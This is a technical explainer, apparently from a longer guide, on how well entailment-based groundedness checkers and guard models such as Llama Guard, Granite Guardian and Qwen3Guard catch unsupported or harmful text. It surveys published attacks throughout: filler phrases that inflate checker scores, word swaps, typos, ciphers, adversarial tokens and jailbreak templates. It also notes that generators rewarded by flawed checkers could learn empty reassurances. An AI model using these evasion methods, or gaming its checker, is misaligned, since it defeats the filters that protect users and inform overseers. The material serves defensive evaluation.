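Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Nine are well supported and score 0.98 each, and the tenth is invented and scores 0.05. The average is (9 × 0.98 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.887, so s is 0.113. A builder who requires average support of at least 0.8 (a threshold θ of about 0.2) will let the answer through. A rule that requires the lowest score to be at least 0.8 would stop it, since the invented claim scores 0.05.

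The average also depends on how much the generator writes. With these scores, an answer containing one invented claim passes the threshold if it also contains five supported ones. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested a similar effect on six programs that score whether a summary agrees with its source. They took summaries containing errors and added random sentences from the source, which were accurate but left the errors in place. For four of the six programs, this often raised the score at least as much as having a person correct the error. A generator that pads its answers with correct background material will have the same effect, even without an attacker.

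The minimum rule can also reject many faithful answers. If the entailment model wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, a faithful answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737. The validator therefore rejects about 26% of such answers. The table compares the two rules using the scores from the example.

| Claims in the answer | Faithful answers rejected by the minimum rule | Invented claims that an average of 0.8 can hide |
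|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 5 | 14% | 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 |
| 20 | 46% | 3 |
| 40 | 70% | 7 |

In practice the errors probably cluster, because an answer in an unusual style may cause several at once. The share of faithful answers rejected would then be lower than in the table, but the same kinds of answer would be rejected repeatedly. If errors were independent, the model would have to reject only 0.3% of supported claims to keep false alarms to 3% of ten-claim answers. That requires a more lenient threshold for each claim, which lets more invented claims through.

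A builder can avoid part of this trade-off by having the validator delete only the claims that fail, instead of rejecting the whole answer. With a 3% false alarm rate, the user then loses about one supported claim in 33, rather than a quarter of all ten-claim answers. But deleting a claim can change the meaning of a later sentence that depends on it, such as "This does not apply to students."

### Shortcuts learned from training data

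Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled, and they can learn regularities that have little to do with meaning, such as word overlap. In ordinary training collections, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that reuses its words, so a model can score well by counting the words they share. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen released HANS, a test set of pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The bank sued the customer" and "The customer sued the bank" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. Models that did well on the standard tests of the time labelled most of the misleading pairs as entailment.

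Other cues are in the hypothesis alone. People paid to write a contradicting sentence often just add "not" or "nobody", so a model can learn to associate those words with contradiction and ignore the premise. A validator that did this would judge a claim by its wording and make little use of the document.

Word overlap is a particularly poor test of whether a generated answer is supported. A generator given the bank's terms tends to repeat their vocabulary even when it states the wrong fee.

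*Adversarial NLI*, a collection by Yixin Nie and colleagues from the same year as HANS, addressed the problem through the training data. Over three rounds, people wrote hypotheses that the current model got wrong, and the researchers trained a new model on them for people to try to fool next. The collection is now commonly used as training data. The model in Guardrails AI's usage example was trained on it, and so was MiniCheck 7B, a widely studied checker with seven billion parameters. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), MiniCheck's developers used 14,000 examples from *Adversarial NLI* and 21,000 written by a large language model.

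Later models still rely on shortcuts, but less than earlier ones. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier that used only surface features, such as word overlap, to predict whether people had judged a summary accurate. They called a summary easy if this classifier was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong and reasonably confident. All six scoring programs did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. The performance of SummaC-Conv, an older program built on an entailment model, dropped sharply as soon as the surface features became less reliable, while a small version of MiniCheck held up better.

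Some of the drop on hard summaries may come from bad labels, because mislabelled examples are likely to appear hard for any sensible classifier. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from fourteen test sets, including some of the same material, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine systems. Differences of a few percentage points between checkers therefore mean little on uncorrected test sets.

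A modern model can also learn a shortcut in its last stage of training. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to label real claims containing numbers as true or false, given the right evidence. The trained model recognised 95.8% of the true claims. When the researchers changed the numbers to make these claims false but kept the same evidence, it labelled only 8.7% of them as false. The same model without this training labelled 62.8% of them as false, so training on ordinary examples had made it much worse at catching the altered claims, which is what a validator needs to do. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to confirm the familiar form of a claim instead of checking it against the evidence.

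### Replacing words one at a time

When a model's shortcut depends on particular words, an attacker can search for those words and change them. In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) ran two published programs that replace words with near-synonyms until an entailment model changes its verdict. They attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, which they had trained for the task. It was right 90.1% of the time on unaltered text. Depending on the settings, the programs changed its verdict in 63% to 83% of attempts when they altered the premise, and in 82% to 90% when they altered the hypothesis.

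The hypothesis is more vulnerable than the premise, which matters because an attacker who influences the generator controls the hypothesis, while the premise comes from the builder's documents. The programs also needed fewer queries to attack the hypothesis, about 15 to 24 on average, compared with 27 to 44 for the premise.

These rates overstate how often a validator would miss an unsupported answer. The researchers counted any change of verdict, including changes from entailment to neutral, which in a validator would be false alarms. Replacing a word can also change the meaning, in which case the new verdict may be correct. For this reason, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) adds similarity of meaning as a second goal in its automated search for misleading claims.

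Koulakos and colleagues tested a defence in which one model explains how the two sentences are related and a second model chooses the label from that explanation alone. With the best explanation-writing model, the success rate of attacks on the hypothesis fell modestly in one setting, from 88.5% to 81.5%, but accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 90.1% to 88.0%.

### Swapped names, wrong numbers and negation

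Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, designed a test that separates word overlap from meaning for programs that score machine translations and summaries by how well they match a reference text. Each test item contains a reference and two candidates, one a paraphrase with the same meaning and the other a near copy with a serious error. For example, if trade is more than $100 billion a year in the reference, the paraphrase writes the amount in words, and the near copy has $814 billion.

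A good scoring program should prefer the paraphrase, and random guessing would be right half the time. Nine of the twelve kinds of error change the meaning: added and missing words, wrong nouns, verbs and adjectives, and altered names, numbers, pronouns and negations. The other three are errors in spelling, grammar and word order. The table gives the results for translations into English.

| Scoring program | All twelve kinds of error | Nine kinds that change meaning |
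|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (counts shared words) | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| BERTScore (compares similarity) | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Entailment model based on RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% |
| Entailment model based on DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% |

ROUGE scored below chance because the near copy shares more words with the reference. The entailment models were right more than 90% of the time on names, numbers, pronouns and negation, but mostly near chance on spelling and grammar. Only the RoBERTa model had been trained on *Adversarial NLI*, yet the DeBERTa model did equally well. Either that training made little difference on these errors or DeBERTa's newer design made up for the lack of it.

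Chen and Eger then took a weighted average of each older program's score and an entailment model's score. They report that this improved robustness by 15% to 30% in relative terms, so a rise from 67% to 82% counts as a gain of about 22%. For translation, the combination worked best when the entailment model had only 20% to 30% of the weight, which also improved agreement with human ratings on ordinary text by 5% to 6%. For summaries, the best weight for the entailment model was 80%.

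This test is easier for entailment models than validation is, because a model only has to choose between two texts, while a validator has to compare the score of a single text with a threshold. If a model gave the paraphrase 0.95 and the near copy 0.85, Chen and Eger would count that as a success, but a validator with a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly accept the near copy. Chen and Eger also used fixed templates to make the alterations and did not adapt them to the model under test.

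Aarnes and Setty tested single claims containing numbers in this way. The table gives the share of altered claims that each model correctly labelled as false. The last two columns show two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained only on unaltered claims and the other on a mixture that included all six kinds of alteration.

| Change to the number | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | Qwen3-8B, trained on altered claims too |
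|---|---|---|---|
| New value with "about" | 92.7% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| New value, digits and words exchanged | 86.1% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 93.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Random number of the same length | 90.1% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| Negated value | 39.2% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Digits replaced by symbols | 17.0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Average | 74.0% | 8.7% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 74% understates its ability. The researchers labelled a claim as false when symbols hid its number, but such a claim doesn't state anything wrong, and a reader might reasonably call it incomplete. On the four kinds of change that substituted a different value, the model caught 86% to 93% of the altered claims.

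The small model's 97.7% also needs caution. When the researchers left hidden numbers out of the training mixture, accuracy on them was 13.4%, so the model hadn't learned to compare numbers in general. They also tried pairs from Wikipedia revisions, in which the claim stays the same and the evidence changes. The model trained on altered claims scored 78.4% on these, down from 91.0% with no training. It accepted evidence of $24.9 million as support for a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because it checked whether the figures were close. Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy to about 98% on both tests.

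The study also shows that a 3% false alarm rate for each claim is optimistic. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, and the model trained on altered claims rejected 7%. At 7%, the minimum rule would reject about half of faithful ten-claim answers. Some of the models' rejections may be justified, since the researchers had removed the fact-checkers' own summaries from the evidence, and what remained may not always have been enough to judge the claim. Aarnes and Setty also left unreadable verdicts out of their accuracy figures. In one further test, the untrained Qwen model gave no readable verdict on 37.5% of the claims.

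Negation can cause errors in both directions. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test set in which adding a single "not" makes some true statements false and some false statements true, so a checker can't succeed by treating "not" as a warning sign. Ramprasad and Wallace found signs that MiniCheck does this. Its score often fell when they rephrased a sentence with a negation but kept the meaning, for example by changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". In customer service, this could cause false alarms on routine sentences such as "you will not be charged".

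### Long documents and claims that need two passages

Entailment models were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, but a validator gives them pages of terms and conditions. In Chen and Eger's tests on summaries, their RoBERTa model preferred the correct text in 86% of cases when the premise was a short reference summary, but in 72% when it was the full news article. The DeBERTa model fell from 81% to 62%. Chen and Eger attribute the drop to training on short sentences.

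With full articles, they also got the best results by using only the probability of contradiction. That is reasonable for ranking summaries but dangerous in a validator. An invented detail that the document never mentions is neutral, so a check for contradictions alone will let it through.

Cutting the document into pieces doesn't always help. Chen and Eger also tested a version of the RoBERTa check that splits both texts into sentences and combines the scores of the sentence pairs. Its accuracy on their altered summaries was 53%, close to guessing, compared with 72% for the same model with whole texts. *PremiseCheck* (2026) compared the two approaches on 6,466 comments from peer reviews of scientific papers, 308 of which contained factual errors. These were reviewers' ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive a checker. MiniCheck scored 59.5 when it checked each whole comment against the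 paper and 54.0 when another model had first split the comment into separate premises. Part of the loss came from premises about general knowledge, which the paper couldn't confirm. Sending those to a different checker raised the score to 56.8. Splitting also adds the splitting model's own errors, particularly if that model is closely related to the generator.

A claim that combines facts from two places causes a different problem. Suppose one passage sets a closing fee of £25, less any loyalty discount, and another gives Gold customers a loyalty discount of £15. Together they support the claim that Gold customers pay £10, but neither supports it alone. A validator that compares each claim with its nearest passage will find no support and raise a false alarm. If the builder lowers the threshold to avoid false alarms, half-supported claims will pass as well. Guardrails AI's validator retrieves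 one block by default, so a builder whose documents are full of exceptions and cross-references would need to raise that number. This helps only up to a point, because the validator also cuts off its input at 256 tokens by default, and an exception at the end of a long passage may never reach the model.

A model given both passages still has to combine them. Seo and colleagues gave MiniCheck 7B and twelve general-purpose language models the full evidence for each claim, and scored each model by averaging its F1 on supported claims and its F1 on unsupported claims. On claims about scientific abstracts, MiniCheck scored 89.8, close to the 93.2 of the best system, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. On Hover, a set of claims that draw on several documents, the scores were 74.9 and 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, they were 59.3 and 75.1.

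Training can narrow this gap. Seo and colleagues generated examples by asking a question about a fact in one Wikipedia article and answering it from a second. They made unsupported versions by removing some of the articles or changing a detail. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data of an eight-billion-parameter checker raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, with small gains elsewhere. This suggests that the weakness of small checkers comes partly from their training data and not only from their size.

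### Raising the score without improving the answer

Ramprasad and Wallace also tried to raise scores deliberately. They looked for wording that was common in high-scoring summaries and chose two short phrases that have no factual content and give a checker no reason to trust the claims beside them. One refers to the document, and the other states that the summary is accurate.

SummaC-Conv, MiniCheck and two other trained programs, UniEval and AlignScore, scored a phrase on its own over 0.2 higher on average than the real summary it replaced. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. The increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries from small language models and those from much better ones. In one example, which the researchers chose because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score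 for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, which would fail a threshold of 0.5 but pass one of 0.3.

The same phrases worked on four programs with different designs, so an attacker would need to know how to get a phrase into the generator's answer, but not which program a product uses. Such phrases may also appear without an attacker. Seo and colleagues point out that developers use fact checkers to reward generators during training. A generator rewarded by a checker with this weakness could learn to produce empty reassurances because they raise its reward.

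Scoring each claim separately and applying the minimum rule should block the simplest form of this, because an extra sentence can't raise a false claim's score if the model never processes the two together. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test that arrangement. They recommend giving more weight to the content that matters in the source, so that filler counts for less.

They tested a small version of MiniCheck, not the seven-billion-parameter version that Seo and colleagues used. None of the three studies, by Ramprasad and Wallace, Seo and colleagues, and Aarnes and Setty, includes the groundedness checkers HHEM from Vectara, Lynx from Patronus AI, or Granite Guardian from IBM. A builder who uses one of those products would have to test it directly on empty phrases and altered numbers.

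GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as a judge, was the exception. The phrases hardly changed its scores, and it reliably rated corrected summaries above faulty ones.

### Supported and still false

An entailment model compares an answer with a premise, and the premise may be wrong. If a bank raised its closing fee from £25 to £30 last month and nobody updated the terms, the terms fully support the false answer of £25, and the validator will reject the true answer of £30. Guardrails AI's documentation has an example of a validator rejecting a sentence described as true or at least not false. Its validator rejects a sentence calling Pluto the farthest planet from the sun because the three source sentences are all about the sun. A comment in the code describes the rejected sentence as unsupported but not false. That is doubtful, since astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, but the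 validator would reject the sentence whether or not it was true.

The premise may also be deliberately false. An attacker can plant a document that misleads the generator and then supports the resulting answer when the validator checks it. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) examines this case with an attacker who doesn't know the defence.

A model judge brings its own knowledge to the comparison, which sometimes helps and sometimes causes errors. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and altered versions of the articles that made false claims look true. They asked GPT-4o mini only whether each summary agreed with its article. With genuine articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, this rose to about 3%, and the gap between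 its scores for supported and unsupported summaries narrowed.

A judge that is less likely to accept answers based on a false document might protect a reader from a planted one. The same tendency is a problem for a company whose documents are newer than the judge's training data. If the training data gave the closing fee as £25, the judge may mark down a correct answer of £30 even when it is given the new terms. Three per cent is a small share, but these errors will fall mainly on facts that have changed, which customers are especially likely to ask about.

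## Guard models trained to flag harmful text

Builders use guard models to stop dangerous answers and the requests that lead to them. An entailment model can't do this because it only checks whether a document supports an answer. If a bank's training manual describes how criminals launder money, for example, the manual fully supports an answer that teaches a customer how to launder it.

### How developers make a guard model

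Developers build a guard model from a general-purpose language model, so it has that model's knowledge of language and some of the gaps in that knowledge. They collect prompts and responses, label each one safe or unsafe, usually with the kind of harm, and train the model further until it reliably writes the right label. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential guard model that classifies both users' prompts and generators' responses. The policy that defines the categories of harm is part of the model's input, so a builder can change the categories without retraining the model.

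Training sets have since grown. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. Much of this data is private, so outsiders can't check whether it includes the prompts that researchers later use as tests.

A guard model's prompt usually consists of the policy, the conversation and a request for a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, prints several of these prompts in full. The one for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard lists 23 categories, from violence to plagiarism, followed by the conversation, enclosed by two markers. The model must then rate the user's message and the response as "safe" or "unsafe" and list the categories violated.

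Other guard models define the task differently. IBM's Granite Guardian checks text against a single criterion, which the builder can write, and answers yes or no. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful, all without being given a list of categories. Google's ShieldGemma has a standard policy that covers only four kinds of harm, so it will probably miss other harmful text that a builder expects it to stop.

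### How a verdict becomes a score

A language model gives a probability to every word it could write next. To get a score from a guard model, a program reads the probabilities of the two label words and ignores the rest:

s = P(unsafe) / [P(unsafe) + P(safe)].

Suppose the guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The score is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33. A validator with a threshold θ of 0.5 lets the text through, and one with a threshold of 0.3 stops it. A program that picks the more likely of the two words is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in its tests.

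A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the text is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose models on the same public test items and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was about 13 percentage points for the guard models, on tests with no known overlap with their training data, and 20.5 points for the general-purpose models. Rescaling the scores, a standard correction, reduced the general-purpose models' gap to between a third and a sixth of its original size without changing any verdicts.

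Hu's results also suggest that the extra training made Llama Guard 3 8B a more useful validator than Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model Meta made it from, although it misses more harmful text. When asked to moderate content, Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost everything, including 85% of harmless items, and missed 8% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged less than 33% of harmless items but missed 34.5% of harmful ones. The two models' results aren't quite comparable, since Hu left one of the seven benchmarks out of the guard model tests.

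A small encoder classifier instead converts the whole text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into one score for each class. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions, has a version with only 22 million parameters. Such a classifier can't write words, explain its verdict or follow a new policy, so its developers have to retrain it to change what it detects. But it is fast. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured about 0.03 seconds per prompt for Prompt Guard 2, compared with 0.19 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

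### Typing errors, disguised words and ciphers

In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested how well guard models recognise harmful requests after small changes. They ran thirteen guard models, and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B prompted to do the same job, on altered versions of 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The changes to keywords included five kinds of typing error and six kinds of disguise, such as look-alike symbols.

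Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for 56% of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face in February 2025, missed 1% of the unsafe prompts in their original form. Each of five kinds of typing error, used alone, raised the miss rate to between 6% and 13%. When the researchers chose the most damaging of the five for each prompt, as an attacker with five tries could, the miss rate was 20%. It would have been about 39% if the misses had been independent, so the model must have tended to miss the same prompts. Bassani and Sanchez report a miss rate of 30% with the most damaging disguise for each prompt, although their table gives 32%.

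Ciphers were more effective. For twelve of the fifteen models, at least one of the three ciphers tested got all 100 unsafe prompts through. The other three models flagged some unsafe prompts in every cipher, but they were reacting to the cipher rather than the message, since they also flagged at least 94% of the harmless prompts written in Morse code and all of those written as number codes.

In the most severe test, a search program used each guard model's weights to find meaningless tokens that would change its verdict when added to a prompt. A single token changed the verdict 44.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 8% to 97%, and was 54% for Llama Guard 3 8B. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81% of the unsafe prompts. IBM had trained Granite Guardian on examples of such tokens, but its four versions still missed 93% to 100% of these prompts.

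This last test comes closest to an adaptive attack, but it assumes a powerful attacker with access to the validator's weights. Those are public for these models but not for most commercial filters. The added tokens also only had to get past the validator, and they might stop the request from working on the generator. Bassani and Sanchez think an attacker could find tokens that work on both, but they did not test this.

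The test set has only 100 prompts, so 20 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from 13% to 29%, and even a model with no misses could have a true rate of 3%. The prompts are also blunt, so subtler requests would probably get through more often. Bassani and Sanchez therefore say that their tests can expose a weakness but can't show that a model is robust.

### When robustness comes from false alarms

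By miss rate alone, Granite Guardian was by far the family most robust to typing errors and disguised words. None of its four versions missed more than 7% of the unsafe prompts, even with the most damaging change applied to each prompt. Its results on safe prompts explain these low miss rates. The table shows the share of prompts that two models flagged after some of the changes.

| Change to the prompt | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: unsafe flagged | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: safe flagged | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe flagged | Llama Guard 3 8B: safe flagged |
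|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| One wrong letter in each keyword | 99% | 27% | 87% | 2% |
| Vowels left out of keywords | 100% | 49% | 78% | 2% |
| Look-alike symbols in keywords | 100% | 92% | 90% | 21% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 79% | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Letters written as number codes | 100% | 100% | 29% | 48% |

Granite Guardian flags safe and unsafe prompts equally often when they are written in number codes, and almost equally often when they are written with look-alike symbols, as a validator that ignored meaning would. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the model has learned to treat disguised words as unsafe regardless of their meaning. This could happen if the training data contained many altered attacks and few altered harmless messages, since odd spelling would then be a reliable sign of an attack.

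Few people with an innocent question would write it in number codes, so those false alarms do little harm. But a bank whose assistant rejected 27% of badly typed questions would turn away many customers, especially people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. Correcting the spelling before the check might reduce both kinds of error. Bassani and Sanchez suggest this but did not test it.

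Some of Granite Guardian's advantage is real. When the researchers put spaces between the letters of keywords, version 3.1 8B still flagged 99% of the unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. They also rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand, using euphemisms and hints. The Granite Guardian models missed 3% to 9% of these, while the others missed 21% to 51%. Odd spelling can't explain that result, because the rewrites were in normal English. However, the researchers didn't test safe prompts written in the same way, so it is unclear how often the models would flag harmless hints.

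The same trade-off appears with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts with a place for the user to insert a request. Bassani and Sanchez tried 84 templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the unsafe requests on average, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template. MD-Judge, a guard model from a university group, missed none, but it flagged 89% of the safe requests in the same templates. Some builders would not call those false alarms, since an application may want to reject anyone who uses a known jailbreak.

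Recognising a known template is a fragile defence. In one published attack, the request sits inside a story within a story. With the original wording, the four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe requests, but three of them flagged at least 92% of safe requests too. After the researchers reworded the template and kept its logic, the four models missed between 29% and 98% of unsafe requests. Bassani and Sanchez take this as a sign that the original template was in the models' training data. The new wording also worked better on all the other models, so it may be a stronger attack, and exposure during training probably explains only part of the change.

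### Public test prompts and new ones

A guard model that recognises particular attacks from its training data will score better on public tests than it would on new attacks, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models for contamination using 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, mainly jailbreaks shared online and harmless conversations. The other 145 were new, and many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

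Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that every model was less accurate on the new prompts, but the two sets are hard to compare because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that flags almost nothing gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on a set with a smaller share of them, even if it is no worse at catching attacks.

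The share of harmful prompts that each model caught is a fairer measure. Young's figures give an approximate value, with a range to cover how each model might have done on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
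| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy while catching about the same share of harmful prompts, so its apparent decline comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts. The falls for the first three models are real. They are also far too large to be due to chance, even though the new set is small and has a margin of error of about eight points. (The sources that Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total, so the calculated shares may be slightly off.)

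One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the models had already seen some of the public prompts in training. The three models that fell furthest in the table were also the best on those prompts, many of which had been online since 2022 or 2023. The training data of the guard models WildGuard and Aegis does overlap with the benchmarks that share their names, so Hu reports those results separately.

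The new prompts may also be harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as requests in a plausible professional setting, so even a model trained on neither set might be expected to miss more of the new ones. Across all ten models, 87.3% of the harmful prompts with a business setting got through. In one published example, a person claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. Either a fraudster or a real supplier might send that message. A guard model whose policy lists violence, weapons and malware could reasonably let it pass.

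Waibl and colleagues' results suggest that a guard model can score highly on direct harmful requests without having memorised them. They tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,100 harmful requests, of which 680 were new: 300 written by hand, and 380 generated by a language model and then reworded. In its stricter mode, it missed about 56 requests. Even if all 56 were new, it caught about 92% of the new requests. The most likely explanation for the fall in Young's test is therefore that Qwen3Guard recognises new examples of familiar kinds of harmful request, but requests in professional settings are not a familiar kind. However, Waibl and colleagues did not test Qwen3Guard on jailbreaks, which made up most of the harmful public prompts in Young's test, so contamination may still have raised its scores on those prompts.

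Testing the models on old requests with added business settings, and on new jailbreaks of an old type, would help to separate the two explanations. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. One person both designed the new prompts and used them to look for weaknesses, and several categories contain only ten prompts.

A guard model can also get an inflated test score when it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the test prompts. In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' test, a small Mistral model came first with a detection rate of about 97%. The researchers had used another Mistral model to generate 380 of the harmful prompts. After a model from outside the test reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other model's score changed much. Since only those 380 prompts had changed, its detection rate on them must have dropped by roughly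 nine points.

### Guard models that answer the request

Guard models sometimes write ordinary text instead of giving a verdict. In Young's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Given harmful prompts, they produced material such as scripts for manipulating people and false news articles. A program identified these cases by looking for long, conversational responses, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

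Young suggests that some prompts make a guard model revert to behaving like the chat assistant it was built from, and warns that this turns a defence into a means of attack. That would be true if an application displayed the guard model's output or passed it on. Most applications only look for a label, so the user would never receive the text, and the more common problem is that the application gets no verdict.

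Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which implies that it gave no readable verdict on the other 38% or so. An application that treats unreadable verdicts as "unsafe" would stop about 88% of the harmful prompts, while one that treats them as "safe" would stop about half. Treating them as "unsafe" would also raise the share of harmless prompts stopped from about 26% to 34%.

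Reading the score from the label words, as described above, avoids unreadable verdicts but can hide the failure that causes them. Suppose the guard model is about to answer the request instead of classifying it, and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, "safe" 0.01 and other words 0.97. The formula still returns a score of 0.67. A builder can catch this by checking that the two label words together have most of the probability. An encoder classifier doesn't have this problem because it doesn't generate text.

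How researchers run a guard model may also affect how often it fails to return a verdict. When Waibl and colleagues gave the same Nemotron model 1,400 prompts in its own input format, it returned a verdict on all of them. But those prompts were plain requests, while Young's were mostly jailbreaks, so the attacks themselves may have caused some of the failures in Young's test.

### How current guard models compare

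Waibl and colleagues' June 2026 comparison reports both misses and false alarms for 33 systems, though not every system was run on every test. The table shows results for seven of them on plain harmful requests and on harmful responses. Lakera Guard is a commercial filter, and the others are guard models that anyone can download.

| Validator | Prompts: miss rate | Prompts: false alarm rate | Responses: miss rate | Responses: false alarm rate |
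|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 6.9% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 7.5% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 12.4% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.6% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |

The best guard models caught as many harmful texts as the best general-purpose models, and the typical guard model was about five times faster. However, these results come from a fixed set of undisguised texts, so they are weak evidence of how well guard models would hold up against an attacker.

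The very low false alarm rates were also measured on easy material. The 300 harmless prompts didn't include borderline ones, such as a question about how poisons work. A validator that flags none of the 300 could still raise false alarms on up to 1.3% of harmless prompts. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, only about 7% of Qwen3Guard's alarms would be real at that rate, compared with about half at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A builder can't tell from a test with 300 harmless prompts which of these rates to expect.

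Qwen3Guard's results also depend on how builders treat its "controversial" verdict. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful. If a builder lets controversial prompts through, the miss rate rises from 5.1% to 17.7%, a bigger change than replacing Qwen3Guard with any of the next three validators in the table.

Waibl and colleagues tested only specialised detectors and general-purpose models on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard missed 4.7% of the harmful prompts but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. PIGuard missed 27.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests. The general-purpose models typically flagged about 14% of the harmless requests. The detectors apparently responded to the form of a jailbreak, much as Granite Guardian responded to odd spelling.

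### One guard model, three miss rates

Three of the studies tested Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, with very different results.

| Test | Harmful items | Llama Guard 3 8B: miss rate | ShieldGemma 9B: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests (Bassani and Sanchez) | 100 | 1% | 28% |
| Six public benchmarks (Hu) | about 600 | 34.5% | 50.2% |
| Mostly jailbreaks (Young) | 935 | 78.2% | 67.8% |

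Llama Guard is much better in the first test and worse in the last. Part of the difference comes from the test items. Hu's include prejudiced statements that contain no insults, and such statements are harder to recognise than a request for a weapon. Many jailbreaks shared online tell a chatbot to adopt a new character and may contain no harmful request. Young counts them as prompts to refuse, but Llama Guard's policy covers harmful content, not jailbreaks as such.

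The instructions around the text can also change the result. Young ran five of the guard models with seven prompt formats. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A published score for ShieldGemma may therefore depend on a format that a builder's application doesn't use.

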